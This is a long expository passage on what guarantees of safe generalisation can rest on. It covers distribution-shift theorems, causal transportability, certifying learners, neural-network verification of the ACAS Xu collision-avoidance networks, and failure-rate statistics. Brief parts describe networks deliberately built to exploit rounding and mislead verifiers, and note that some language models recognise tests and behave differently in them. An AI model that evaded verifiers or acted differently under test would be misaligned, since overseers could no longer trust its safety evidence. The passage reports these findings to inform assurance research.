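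In the cats and dogs example, let the features be the animal and the colour of the pixel. With k = 1, the animal rule is the only available rule that fits the training photographs, because the pixel rule uses both features. If the correct rule also uses only one feature, the guarantee extends to yellow-pixel photographs as long as the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same. With k = 2, the pixel rule is also available and fits equally well. The guarantee does not extend to yellow-pixel photographs for a classifier that learned the pixel rule, because it requires the distribution of pixel colours to stay the same, and that distribution changes.

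This case also shows why the requirement must cover the learned rule's features. Suppose the animal rule is correct and the proportions of cats and dogs are unchanged. The correct rule's only feature then keeps the same distribution, but the pixel rule still fails on every yellow-pixel photograph.

We can check part of this with data. If we can see which features the learned rule uses, unlabelled photographs from the new camera will show whether those features have changed. But we don't know which features the correct rule uses, and we can't tell from the red-pixel photographs whether it needs one or two.

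### Whether given features answer Goodman

Aaronson and colleagues apply the theorem to "grue" by describing each stone with two features, the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The "green" rule outputs e. The "grue" rule outputs e before some time T and 1 − e afterwards. It uses both features, so only the "green" rule is available when k = 1.

As with the cats and dogs, a different description reverses this. If z equals e before T and 1 − e afterwards, the "grue" rule outputs z alone. If half the stones in each period are emeralds, e and z are each 1 for half the stones in both periods, so both keep their distributions. The theorem applies to either description, and with k = 1 it supports "green" under the original description and "grue" under the new one. These guarantees are consistent because each assumes that the correct rule uses a single feature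 of its own description. At most one of these assumptions is true, and we can't tell which from stones examined before T.

Aaronson and colleagues accept that a different description would favour the other rule, but they reply that experience always comes through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This reply has some merit. A camera records colours, whereas a device that recorded z would need a clock. If the equipment determines the features before any data arrive, nobody can choose a description afterwards to suit a favourite rule.

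But a fact about the equipment doesn't establish anything about emeralds. An ordinary camera also took the photographs in the archivist's collection, where the pixel rule is correct. The features that a camera supplies are also just pixels, and no rule that uses only a few pixels can distinguish cats from dogs. A person or a network has to construct the feature "which animal" from thousands of pixels, and a network trained only on red-pixel photographs could construct x XOR y instead. Taking features as given therefore doesn't answer Goodman, but it does replace a general preference for simplicity with a claim about particular features, which is easier to investigate.

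Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that does not depend on the choice of axes. It covers rules of the form g(Wx), where x is the list of n input numbers, W is a table of weights that turns them into k weighted sums, and g is a function of those sums. The theorem now requires that the part of the input on which the learned and correct rules depend keeps its distribution. This independence from the choice of axes suits neural networks, because their first layer usually mixes the inputs in the same way.

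This version is worse at excluding the pixel rule. If the inputs x and y are the animal and the pixel's colour, the single sum x + y is enough to compute x XOR y, since the answer is 1 when the sum is 1 and 0 when it is 0 or 2. Both rules therefore count as one-dimensional unless we also restrict g, for instance to a single cut-off. We need some restriction on g anyway, because even with one fixed g, the set of rules we get by varying the weights can have infinite VC dimension. For the well-behaved functions g that Aaronson and colleagues consider, the VC dimension can grow in proportion to n rather than log n, so many more examples are needed.

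### Sparse rules from California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues checked whether sparsity helps on real data by using the 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained on people in California and tested on people in Texas, after restricting both groups to the 30 most common occupations in California. This left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans, each described by 711 numeric columns. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, and they varied the penalty to change how many columns the model used. The table gives averages over five random splits of the Californian data. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on people above and below the income threshold.

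| Columns used (approx.) | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns a model uses rises from 102 to 702, its accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changes, but its accuracy on Texans falls by more than nine points. Models that used more columns also used ones whose distributions differed more between the states. Some of that difference comes from how the data were coded, because any column for a category found only in California was zero for every Texan.

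Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the theorem's premise. They compared the columns one at a time instead of jointly, and they do not know which features the correct rule uses. They also needed Texan labels to discover that 102 columns worked best. Someone with only Californian labels would probably have chosen about 449 columns and lost half a point in Texas. That loss is small, but they could not have known beforehand that it would be.

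### Effects in a different population

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial took place in one population and the patients are in another. Suppose a treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.1 in young people and by 0.3 in old people. If half the people in the trial are old, the average effect is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

In a population that is 80 percent old, it is

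0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

The second calculation assumes that age is the only relevant difference between the populations, so that the treatment has the same effect on old people in both. If most old people in the new population already take a drug that cancels the treatment, the effect among them might be zero, which would make the average effect only 0.02.

In the 2010s the computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a general theory of such calculations, called *transportability*. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and marks every variable that may work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that nothing relevant to it has changed. The researcher then applies rules of inference to find out whether the effect in the new population can be calculated from the trial and observations of that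 population, and if so, by what formula.

The diagram matters because the correct formula can differ even when the numbers are the same. Suppose the trial recorded grey hair instead of age, and all the old people in it had grey hair but none of the young people did. The measured effects are again 0.1 without grey hair and 0.3 with it. In the new population, 80 percent have grey hair. If that is because 80 percent are old, the average effect is 0.26. But if half are old, as in the trial, and some of the young people dye their hair grey, the average effect is still 0.20. The counts of grey hair are the same in both cases, so choosing the formula depends on what people know about hair and age.

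We can calculate a classifier's accuracy in the same way. The classifier in the earlier example labelled 987 of 988 day photographs correctly but only 3 of 12 night photographs. If a fifth of the photographs in use are night scenes, and time of day is the only relevant difference, we should expect an accuracy of about 85 percent, though this estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 night photographs. If the test had included no night photographs, we could not have calculated the expected accuracy, because the formula requires the accuracy on night scenes.

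Observing the new population is enough to learn its age distribution, but not to establish that age is the only difference that matters. A second trial there could test this assumption, but it would also measure the effect directly, making it unnecessary to transport the first trial's result. Support for the assumption usually comes from knowledge of how the treatment works, similar results in several other populations, or other such evidence.

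### Smooth functions

Engineers and physicists often want to extrapolate a quantity, such as the weight of an aircraft wing, from a formula or simulation that is slow to run. In these cases, the premise can be about the form of the function. A function is *holomorphic* in a region of the complex plane if it has a derivative at every point of that region, which is a much stronger condition than being smooth on the real line. If the region is connected, the function's values on any short interval within it determine the function throughout the region. This premise would exclude the process that equals sin x up to π and sin x + c(x − π) beyond it, because it has a kink at π.

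If we knew the function exactly everywhere between −1 and 1, the premise would let us extrapolate by deduction. Real data are finite and contain errors, so we need to know how far from the data predictions remain accurate. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study this for polynomials and certain neural networks in *Into the Danger Zone*.

For a function of one variable, how far extrapolation can reach depends on where in the complex plane the function stops being holomorphic. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real x, but it becomes infinite at i and −i. The largest ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 whose interior excludes both points crosses the real line at ±√2, about 1.41 from zero. Polynomials fitted between −1 and 1 approach the function out to that distance, but not beyond it, as their degree rises.

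Errors in the data also cause larger prediction errors farther from the data. One polynomial of degree 20 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 but reaches 524,288 at x = 1.25. An error of this shape that is no larger than one millionth in the data could therefore change the prediction at 1.25 by about 0.5. Using a lower degree limits this amplification, but the prediction then improves only as a power of the amount of data, not exponentially.

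Adcock and colleagues find that functions of many variables can be extrapolated stably without this loss if they depend ever more smoothly on the later variables. Their theorem allows infinitely many variables, each ranging between −1 and 1 in the training data and between −ω and ω in use. Apart from error due to noise, the largest error falls roughly in proportion to m^(1 − 1/p), where m is the number of examples and p is between 0 and 1. The error falls faster when p is smaller. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs in the wider range, even one entirely outside the training range.

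How far that range extends depends on smoothness well beyond it. Among other things, the function must be holomorphic and bounded on ellipses that reach some distance R in every variable at once. The guarantee then covers

ω < (s + 1/s)/2, where s = R^(p/(2 − p)).

If R = 8 and p = 1/2, then s = 2 and the limit is 1.25, with an error roughly proportional to 1/m. Raising p to 2/3 extends the limit to about 1.59, but the error then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. So to predict slightly past 1, we need an assumption about the function's behaviour as far out as 8. For variables that matter less and less, the permitted ranges can grow without bound.

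Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption and note that people usually do not know how smooth their function is. Their method runs without that knowledge, but anyone who relies on the guarantee at a particular distance needs it. Measurements between −1 and 1 cannot provide it. For example, adding 10⁻⁹/(1.2 − x) to a function changes its values in that range by at most 5 × 10⁻⁹, but makes the function infinite at 1.2. Mathematics can sometimes help, because the solutions of many differential equations are provably holomorphic in the equations' parameters. The remaining doubt is then whether the equation describes the real system.

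The networks in the theorem for neural networks also differ considerably from those in ordinary use, since Adcock and colleagues constructed them to imitate polynomials. Smoothness cannot directly justify a label for a yellow-pixel photograph, because a holomorphic function that takes only the values 0 and 1 on an interval must be constant there.

### Unseen combinations

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use a different assumption about functional form to predict the effect of several drugs together from data on each drug alone. Suppose two drugs are given at doses x₁ and x₂, and the response is x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁·x₂ plus random noise. When a patient takes only one drug, x₁·x₂ is zero, so no amount of such data can determine c.

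Their model requires some of the randomness to enter earlier. In its simplest form, the response is

Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + h(ε)),

where ε is random, β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights, g is a nonlinear function, and Y always rises or always falls as ε increases. A patient who takes one drug can now provide information about both together, because random variation sometimes moves the total inside g to a value that the two doses would usually produce. By matching the whole spread of responses at each single dose, and not only the average, one can recover g, h and the weights. The full model adds a separate effect for each drug and allows several interactions.

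This guarantee covers new combinations of doses that each occurred separately, but not higher doses. It depends on where the randomness enters, which the single-drug data do not fully determine. Šola and colleagues say that their neural-network implementation does not explicitly enforce all the assumptions, so the theorem does not fully support the program's predictions.

### Algorithms that certify or decline

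All these guarantees leave it to the user to decide whether the new conditions meet the premise. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed making part of that decision the algorithm's job. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, the algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. It either accepts and returns a rule, or rejects and returns none. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

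- *Soundness*: if it accepts, its rule has an error rate of at most ε in the new conditions.
- *Completeness*: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

An algorithm that always rejected would be sound but useless, and completeness excludes it.

One method looks for inputs on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. Suppose the correct rule has the form "dog if it weighs more than t kilograms, otherwise cat". In training, the heaviest cat weighs 5.0 kilograms and the lightest dog 5.2, so t lies between the two. The algorithm sets t to 5.1 and receives the weights of 1,000 new animals. If only 3 of them fall between 5.0 and 5.2 kilograms, all the rules that fit the training data agree about the other 997, and the algorithm can certify an error rate below 1 percent. It can do so even if some new dogs weigh 60 kilograms and no dog in training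 weighed more than 30. If 300 of the new animals fall in the gap, the algorithm rejects.

If the set of rules for the red-pixel photographs contains the animal rule and the pixel rule, the two give different answers for every yellow-pixel photograph, so an algorithm of this kind should reject when all the new photographs have yellow pixels. If the set contains only the animal rule and its reverse, the algorithm accepts the animal rule, which is a mistake if the pixel rule is correct. Likewise, the certificate about weights guarantees nothing if the new animals include adult dogs of 2 kilograms, and weighing the animals does not reveal this.

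Klivans and colleagues allow for the possibility that no rule in the set is perfect. They use a quantity λ, the smallest sum of training error and error under the new conditions that any single rule in the set achieves. If the pixel rule is correct and the set contains only the animal rule and its reverse, each rule in the set is wrong on every case either in training or under the new conditions, so λ = 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error that depends on λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that we generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the new conditions.

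He does remove another term from the bound. The earlier guarantee for imperfect rules allowed a new error of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the set. If λ is 0.08 and opt is 0.05, that is 0.13 plus ε. For each rule f in the set, Stavropoulos takes the frequency with which the learned rule h disagrees with f on the new inputs and subtracts f's training error. He calls the largest of these differences the *shift multiaccuracy error*, and it requires no new labels. Now let f be the rule that achieves λ. When h is wrong about a new input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too, so

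new error of h ≤ (disagreement of h and f) + (new error of f).

The disagreement is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus f's training error. Therefore, h's new error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ. If the algorithm gets the shift multiaccuracy error below ε, the bound in the example is 0.08 plus ε.

In high dimensions, listing the surviving rules is often impractical, so Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan also compare the averages of the features, their squares and their products in the training inputs with those in the new inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, and these averages determine its mean. If the averages match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the new ones. This method works for several standard sets of rules when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal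 distribution. For some other sets, any algorithm that certifies its result takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, although ordinary learning is considerably faster.

The early algorithms could reject because of a minuscule change in the inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must accept whenever the two distributions are close. Other algorithms reject single inputs instead of the whole new collection, so the shelter could use the classifier for most photographs and send the doubtful ones to a person. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting single inputs and rejecting whole collections are equally hard, up to a moderate increase in computing time. Even for rules that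 draw a single flat boundary between two classes, an efficient general algorithm for either task would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Efficient certification therefore seems to need either an assumption about the training distribution or more access to labels. The same paper shows that more access to labels is enough for flat boundaries, if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the new collection.

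*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) presents the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. They assume nothing about the new inputs but require extreme values to be rare in the training inputs. The fastest handles networks with a single hidden layer and needs stronger conditions on the training data.

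## Machine-checked proofs about trained networks

To guarantee a rule's error rate, the certifying algorithms need labelled data and assumptions about which rules could be correct. A *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network's weights, a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output. It uses no training data, so a proof holds whether or not any input in the region occurred in training.

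### How a verifier works

Many networks consist largely of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is linear in each of its two cases, active and inactive. Once we fix the case for every unit, the whole network is a linear function, and finding its largest value on a region with flat sides is a routine calculation.

Take a network with one input x and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that y ≤ 2 for every x from −1 to 2. Two units give four cases:

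| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Inputs in this case | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | x | 2 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 | x − x | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cases cover every input in the region, so the property holds. The property y ≤ 1.5 would not hold, because the first case includes a counterexample, such as x = 2.

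A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so verifiers try to settle many cases at once by bounding the output. The crudest way is to bound each unit separately. ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 3. That is true but too weak, because no single x makes both units large. A better way is to replace each unit with a straight line that is never below it on the region:

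ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (2 − x)/3.

Adding these gives y ≤ (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 when x is at most 2. This proves the property without splitting any unit into its two cases. The best current tools pass linear bounds like these through the network layer by layer, and split a unit only where the bounds are too loose.

If the training data contained only x = −1, 0 and 1, the proof would still cover x = 1.7. The conclusion follows deductively from the network's weights, which anyone can read, with no assumption that new inputs resemble the training inputs.

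A verifier could check the half of the pixel premise that concerns the classifier's answers. For a single photograph, the region to check is that photograph with every possible colour in the corner. To cover all photographs at once, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the corner. If the network had learned the pixel rule, the verifier could find a picture for which the copies give different answers, even before the shelter had any photographs with a yellow pixel.

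### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The system chooses which network to run based on the previous advisory and how soon the aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

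*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The program treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables that can be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the variables determined which case applied to each of the others.

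The program checked ten properties, some on one network and some on many, for a total of 171 checks. It proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. For example, it proved for all 42 networks tested that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. One property, about distant and slow intruders, took a total of about 110 hours for the 41 networks on which the program succeeded.

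Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were to the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. In the remaining counterexample, a network disagreed with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain that network.

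### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 properties and refuted 47. In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions.

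The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Each concerns small changes to one particular photograph, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image.

Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Each question was whether a network's answer stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some of these may be wrong. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the people who set these questions had already removed the images for which they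 could find one. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers to other questions.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but a large gap remains between what it gets right and what anyone can prove. One network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of a standard set of small images correctly. Its makers could prove that 66.0 percent of the images would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

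Large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG16. Even if verifiers could handle them, a proof that a network maps a region of inputs to a set of outputs would not amount to a proof of safety. Anyone who uses it in a wider safety argument must add three premises:

- the property captures what safety requires;
- the region contains the inputs that the system will receive in use;
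- the program that runs computes the same function as the mathematical model in the proof.

### Whether the property captures safety

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice, and none is a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, and every turn changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the networks' next inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer argue in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that a guarantee of safety must therefore account for the motion of the aircraft.

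Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. They started from the *near mid-air collisions*, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. They divided these states into small cells and worked backwards one second at a time. For each cell, they calculated which earlier states lead to it under each advisory, and kept those in which the networks would give that advisory. If a chain of these states reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

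To find out what the networks advise throughout a cell, Bak and Tran changed the system so that it rounds positions, headings and speeds before running a network. All states in a cell then get the same advice, so running the network once is enough to determine it.

The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft came just as dangerously close. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. None of this contradicts what Katz and colleagues proved, but it does show that proving those properties established little about collisions. It doesn't show that any system in service is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

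Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, each batch contained 0.07 near collisions on average, so more than nine in ten batches contained none.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system never leads to a near collision in part of its operating range, when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks the distance between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say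 known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Whether the region covers real use

Verifiers need a mathematical description of the region, and the regions they can handle are often much smaller than the range of conditions a network meets in use. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns cameras on indoor robots. The networks must recognise an object even if the camera moves slightly, and the best tools proved this for 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, so a robot driving around a room will leave such a region immediately.

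For many changes, nobody can write down the region directly. Another set of questions is about whether a network still recognises handwritten digits when they are slanted. Its designers trained a second network to produce slanted versions of a digit, and defined the region as everything the second network produces from a certain range of settings. Several tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs don't show whether the region includes the way people slant their digits, which depends on how well the second network learned to imitate real handwriting.

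The same difficulty arises with language. One set of 1,080 verification problems concerns small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The region in each problem is the smallest box containing the numbers for a sentence and various rewordings of it. The best tools proved that the network gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also take the language model's output as given.

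The ACAS Xu networks also operate only within a limited region, since the system does nothing until the intruder is within 60,760 feet. In one of Bak and Tran's near collisions, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

### Whether the running program matches the model

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, and the order of the operations can then change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Therefore

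(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Suppose a network calculates this sum and adds 100 × (1 − sum) to its output. In exact arithmetic the sum is 1, so the extra term is 0, and a verifier can correctly prove that it never changes the output. On a computer that performs the operations in the first order, the term is 100.

Nobody would accidentally write a network that uses rounding error to mislead a verifier, but someone could do it deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard warned that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or malicious networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the precision and order of operations on the computer running them and change their behaviour accordingly.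 These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Some of those verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their bounds apply to the network's output in exact arithmetic, which can differ from what a particular computer produces.

In an ordinary network, rounding usually matters only when the output is very close to the limit. The competition's organisers had to deal with such cases in 2026, and now run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of a standard program. If a counterexample breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, they don't count it against a tool that reported a proof. They acknowledge that whether a borderline case counts as a violation still depends on the software that runs the network.

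The verifier can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues conceded that this "does not guarantee soundness". In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, but even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers would like every tool to eventually output its proof, so that a simpler program can check it.

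Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did, avoids much of this trouble. It leaves finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run the actual network on each one. This is perfect induction in the old sense, because it covers every case. It is practical for a network with five input variables, but there are far too many possible photographs to check.

### Fetzer's argument

However carefully a proof treats rounding, it still assumes that the chips work as designed. The philosopher James Fetzer turned this into a general argument in 1988, and his article *Program Verification* (reprinted in 2001) started a long dispute among computer scientists. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, explains that Fetzer saw a "category error" in the whole enterprise, because a program is not a mathematical object but something stored in the memory of a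 physical computer. In outline, the argument is this:

1. A proof establishes only what follows from its premises.
2. A running program is a physical process.
3. We know only from experience how a physical machine will respond to an instruction.
4. Therefore no proof can establish by logic alone what a running program will do.

Fetzer went further and concluded that program verification is impossible in principle. A letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that he had misrepresented the purpose of verification, which was never to give an absolute guarantee. Paulson makes a related point about security proofs, which usually assume that nobody can break the encryption. Each such assumption needs support, but the support doesn't have to be a formal proof.

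Ladkin (2019) gives a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. To verify a program is to prove that it meets some specification. Every program, including one that runs on a physical machine, meets a specification that is a logical truth, such as "the program either halts or does not". So at least one kind of verification is possible. Ladkin had offered the same counterexample in the exchange *Scalability of Formal Methods* (2014), where Patrick Graydon objected that nobody cares about a specification that allows a program to do anything.

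Both seem to be right. Ladkin's example refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only because its specification excludes nothing. Verifying against a specification that excludes some physical behaviour requires a premise about the machine. Edgar Daylight has complained that researchers still tend to say "the program" when they mean a mathematical representation of it, and the phrase "verified network" can lead to the same confusion.

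For a learned system, though, the premise about the machine is usually the least worrying of the three. It rests on induction, but engineers have tested processors on enormous numbers of calculations. A new kind of photograph gives us reason to doubt that the property and the region still fit, but no special reason to expect the processor to add incorrectly.

### Proofs from understanding a network's mechanism

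The general methods for splitting and bounding do not use information about what a network has learned to do. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what procedure a trained network follows, and knowing the procedure can make a proof shorter. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

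Suppose the network's input is four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. We can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, but with five numbers there would be over a billion. If we have worked out that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, we could instead check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs attracts sufficiently more attention, and that the network copies each number correctly. Together, these checks give a minimum for the network's accuracy on all inputs.

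The proof doesn't depend on the explanation being correct. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed minimum is low but still true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to grade explanations. A good explanation should give a high minimum from a short proof. The paper also cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It treats the link between faithful explanations and better proofs as established, although Gross and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary.

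The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, because the proof must assume that every piece of it has the worst possible effect. If there are 100 such pieces and each can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, although shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

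Their example also has an advantage that most tasks lack, because "the largest of these numbers" has an exact definition that covers every possible input. "Cat" has no such definition, so a proof of this kind could not establish a cat classifier's accuracy on new photographs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof from the network to its effects on the world. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide guarantees this strong, and that systems with these guarantees could still compete with systems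 without them.

The proof therefore depends on the world model, which must contain everything about the system's surroundings that we would otherwise have to learn from experience. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modelled a single highway lane with cars ahead and behind. They proved that a controller which keeps to certain rules never causes a collision, however long the journey, even if reaction times and braking forces vary. But when they compared their model with the simulator provided for the problem, they found that the simulator did not match its own written specification. They tried to correct the mismatches and found many counterexamples that pointed to faults in the simulator. If a formal description and a simulator of a simple highway disagree, a description of real traffic could easily be wrong too.

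One response is to make the world model more permissive, as Prebet and colleagues did by allowing braking forces to vary. A model that allows more behaviour is less likely to exclude what really happens. But if it allows too much, it includes accidents that no controller can prevent, so no controller can be proved safe. Another response is to monitor the system in use and switch to a simple fallback, such as braking, when the surroundings no longer fit the model. This helps only if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and the fallback is itself safe in conditions outside the model.

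The 2026 competition included problems with this structure, but they are small compared with verifying a chatbot, whose world model would have to include the people who read its answers. In one set, the tools had to prove or refute safety properties over a whole range of states for control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12 questions, half of them with counterexamples. Another set concerned the stability of a controller for a small drone, and the best tools proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the rest. The world model for the drone was a neural network that the designers had trained to approximate the equations of its flight, so the proofs themselves depend on how well a learned system matches those equations.

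## Test statistics and operating records

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, the usual alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. The best possible result is no failures in any of those runs.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were 3/n or more, this would be at most e^(−3), or just under 5 percent. So after n clean trials we can say with 95 percent confidence that

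p < 3/n.

Three thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 0.001. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.0016.

As with the bag of coins, the 95 percent describes the test, and we would need a prior probability to say how likely this particular system is to be good enough.

The bound does not depend on how the system works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a thermostat. But it holds for future cases only if they come from the same process as the trials. That premise also fails if the system can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, as some large language models can.

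Suppose that 10 percent of future cases will come from a new process about which we know nothing, and let q be the failure rate on those cases. The overall failure rate is then 0.9p + 0.1q. We know that p is below 0.001, but q could be anything up to 1, so the bound becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

about a hundred times the old one. Three million more clean trials of the old kind would only bring it down to about 0.1. The worst case can really happen, as when a classifier that has learned the pixel rule is given photographs with yellow pixels.

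A few hundred trials on the new cases help far more. After 300 trials without a failure, q is below 0.01 and the overall rate is below 0.0019. The overall figure combines two bounds, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, so our confidence in it is at least 90 percent. We can run these trials only if we know that the new process exists and can sample from it. Otherwise, to claim an overall rate below 0.002, we have to assume that new cases will make up no more than about one in a thousand of all cases.

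### One failure in a billion hours

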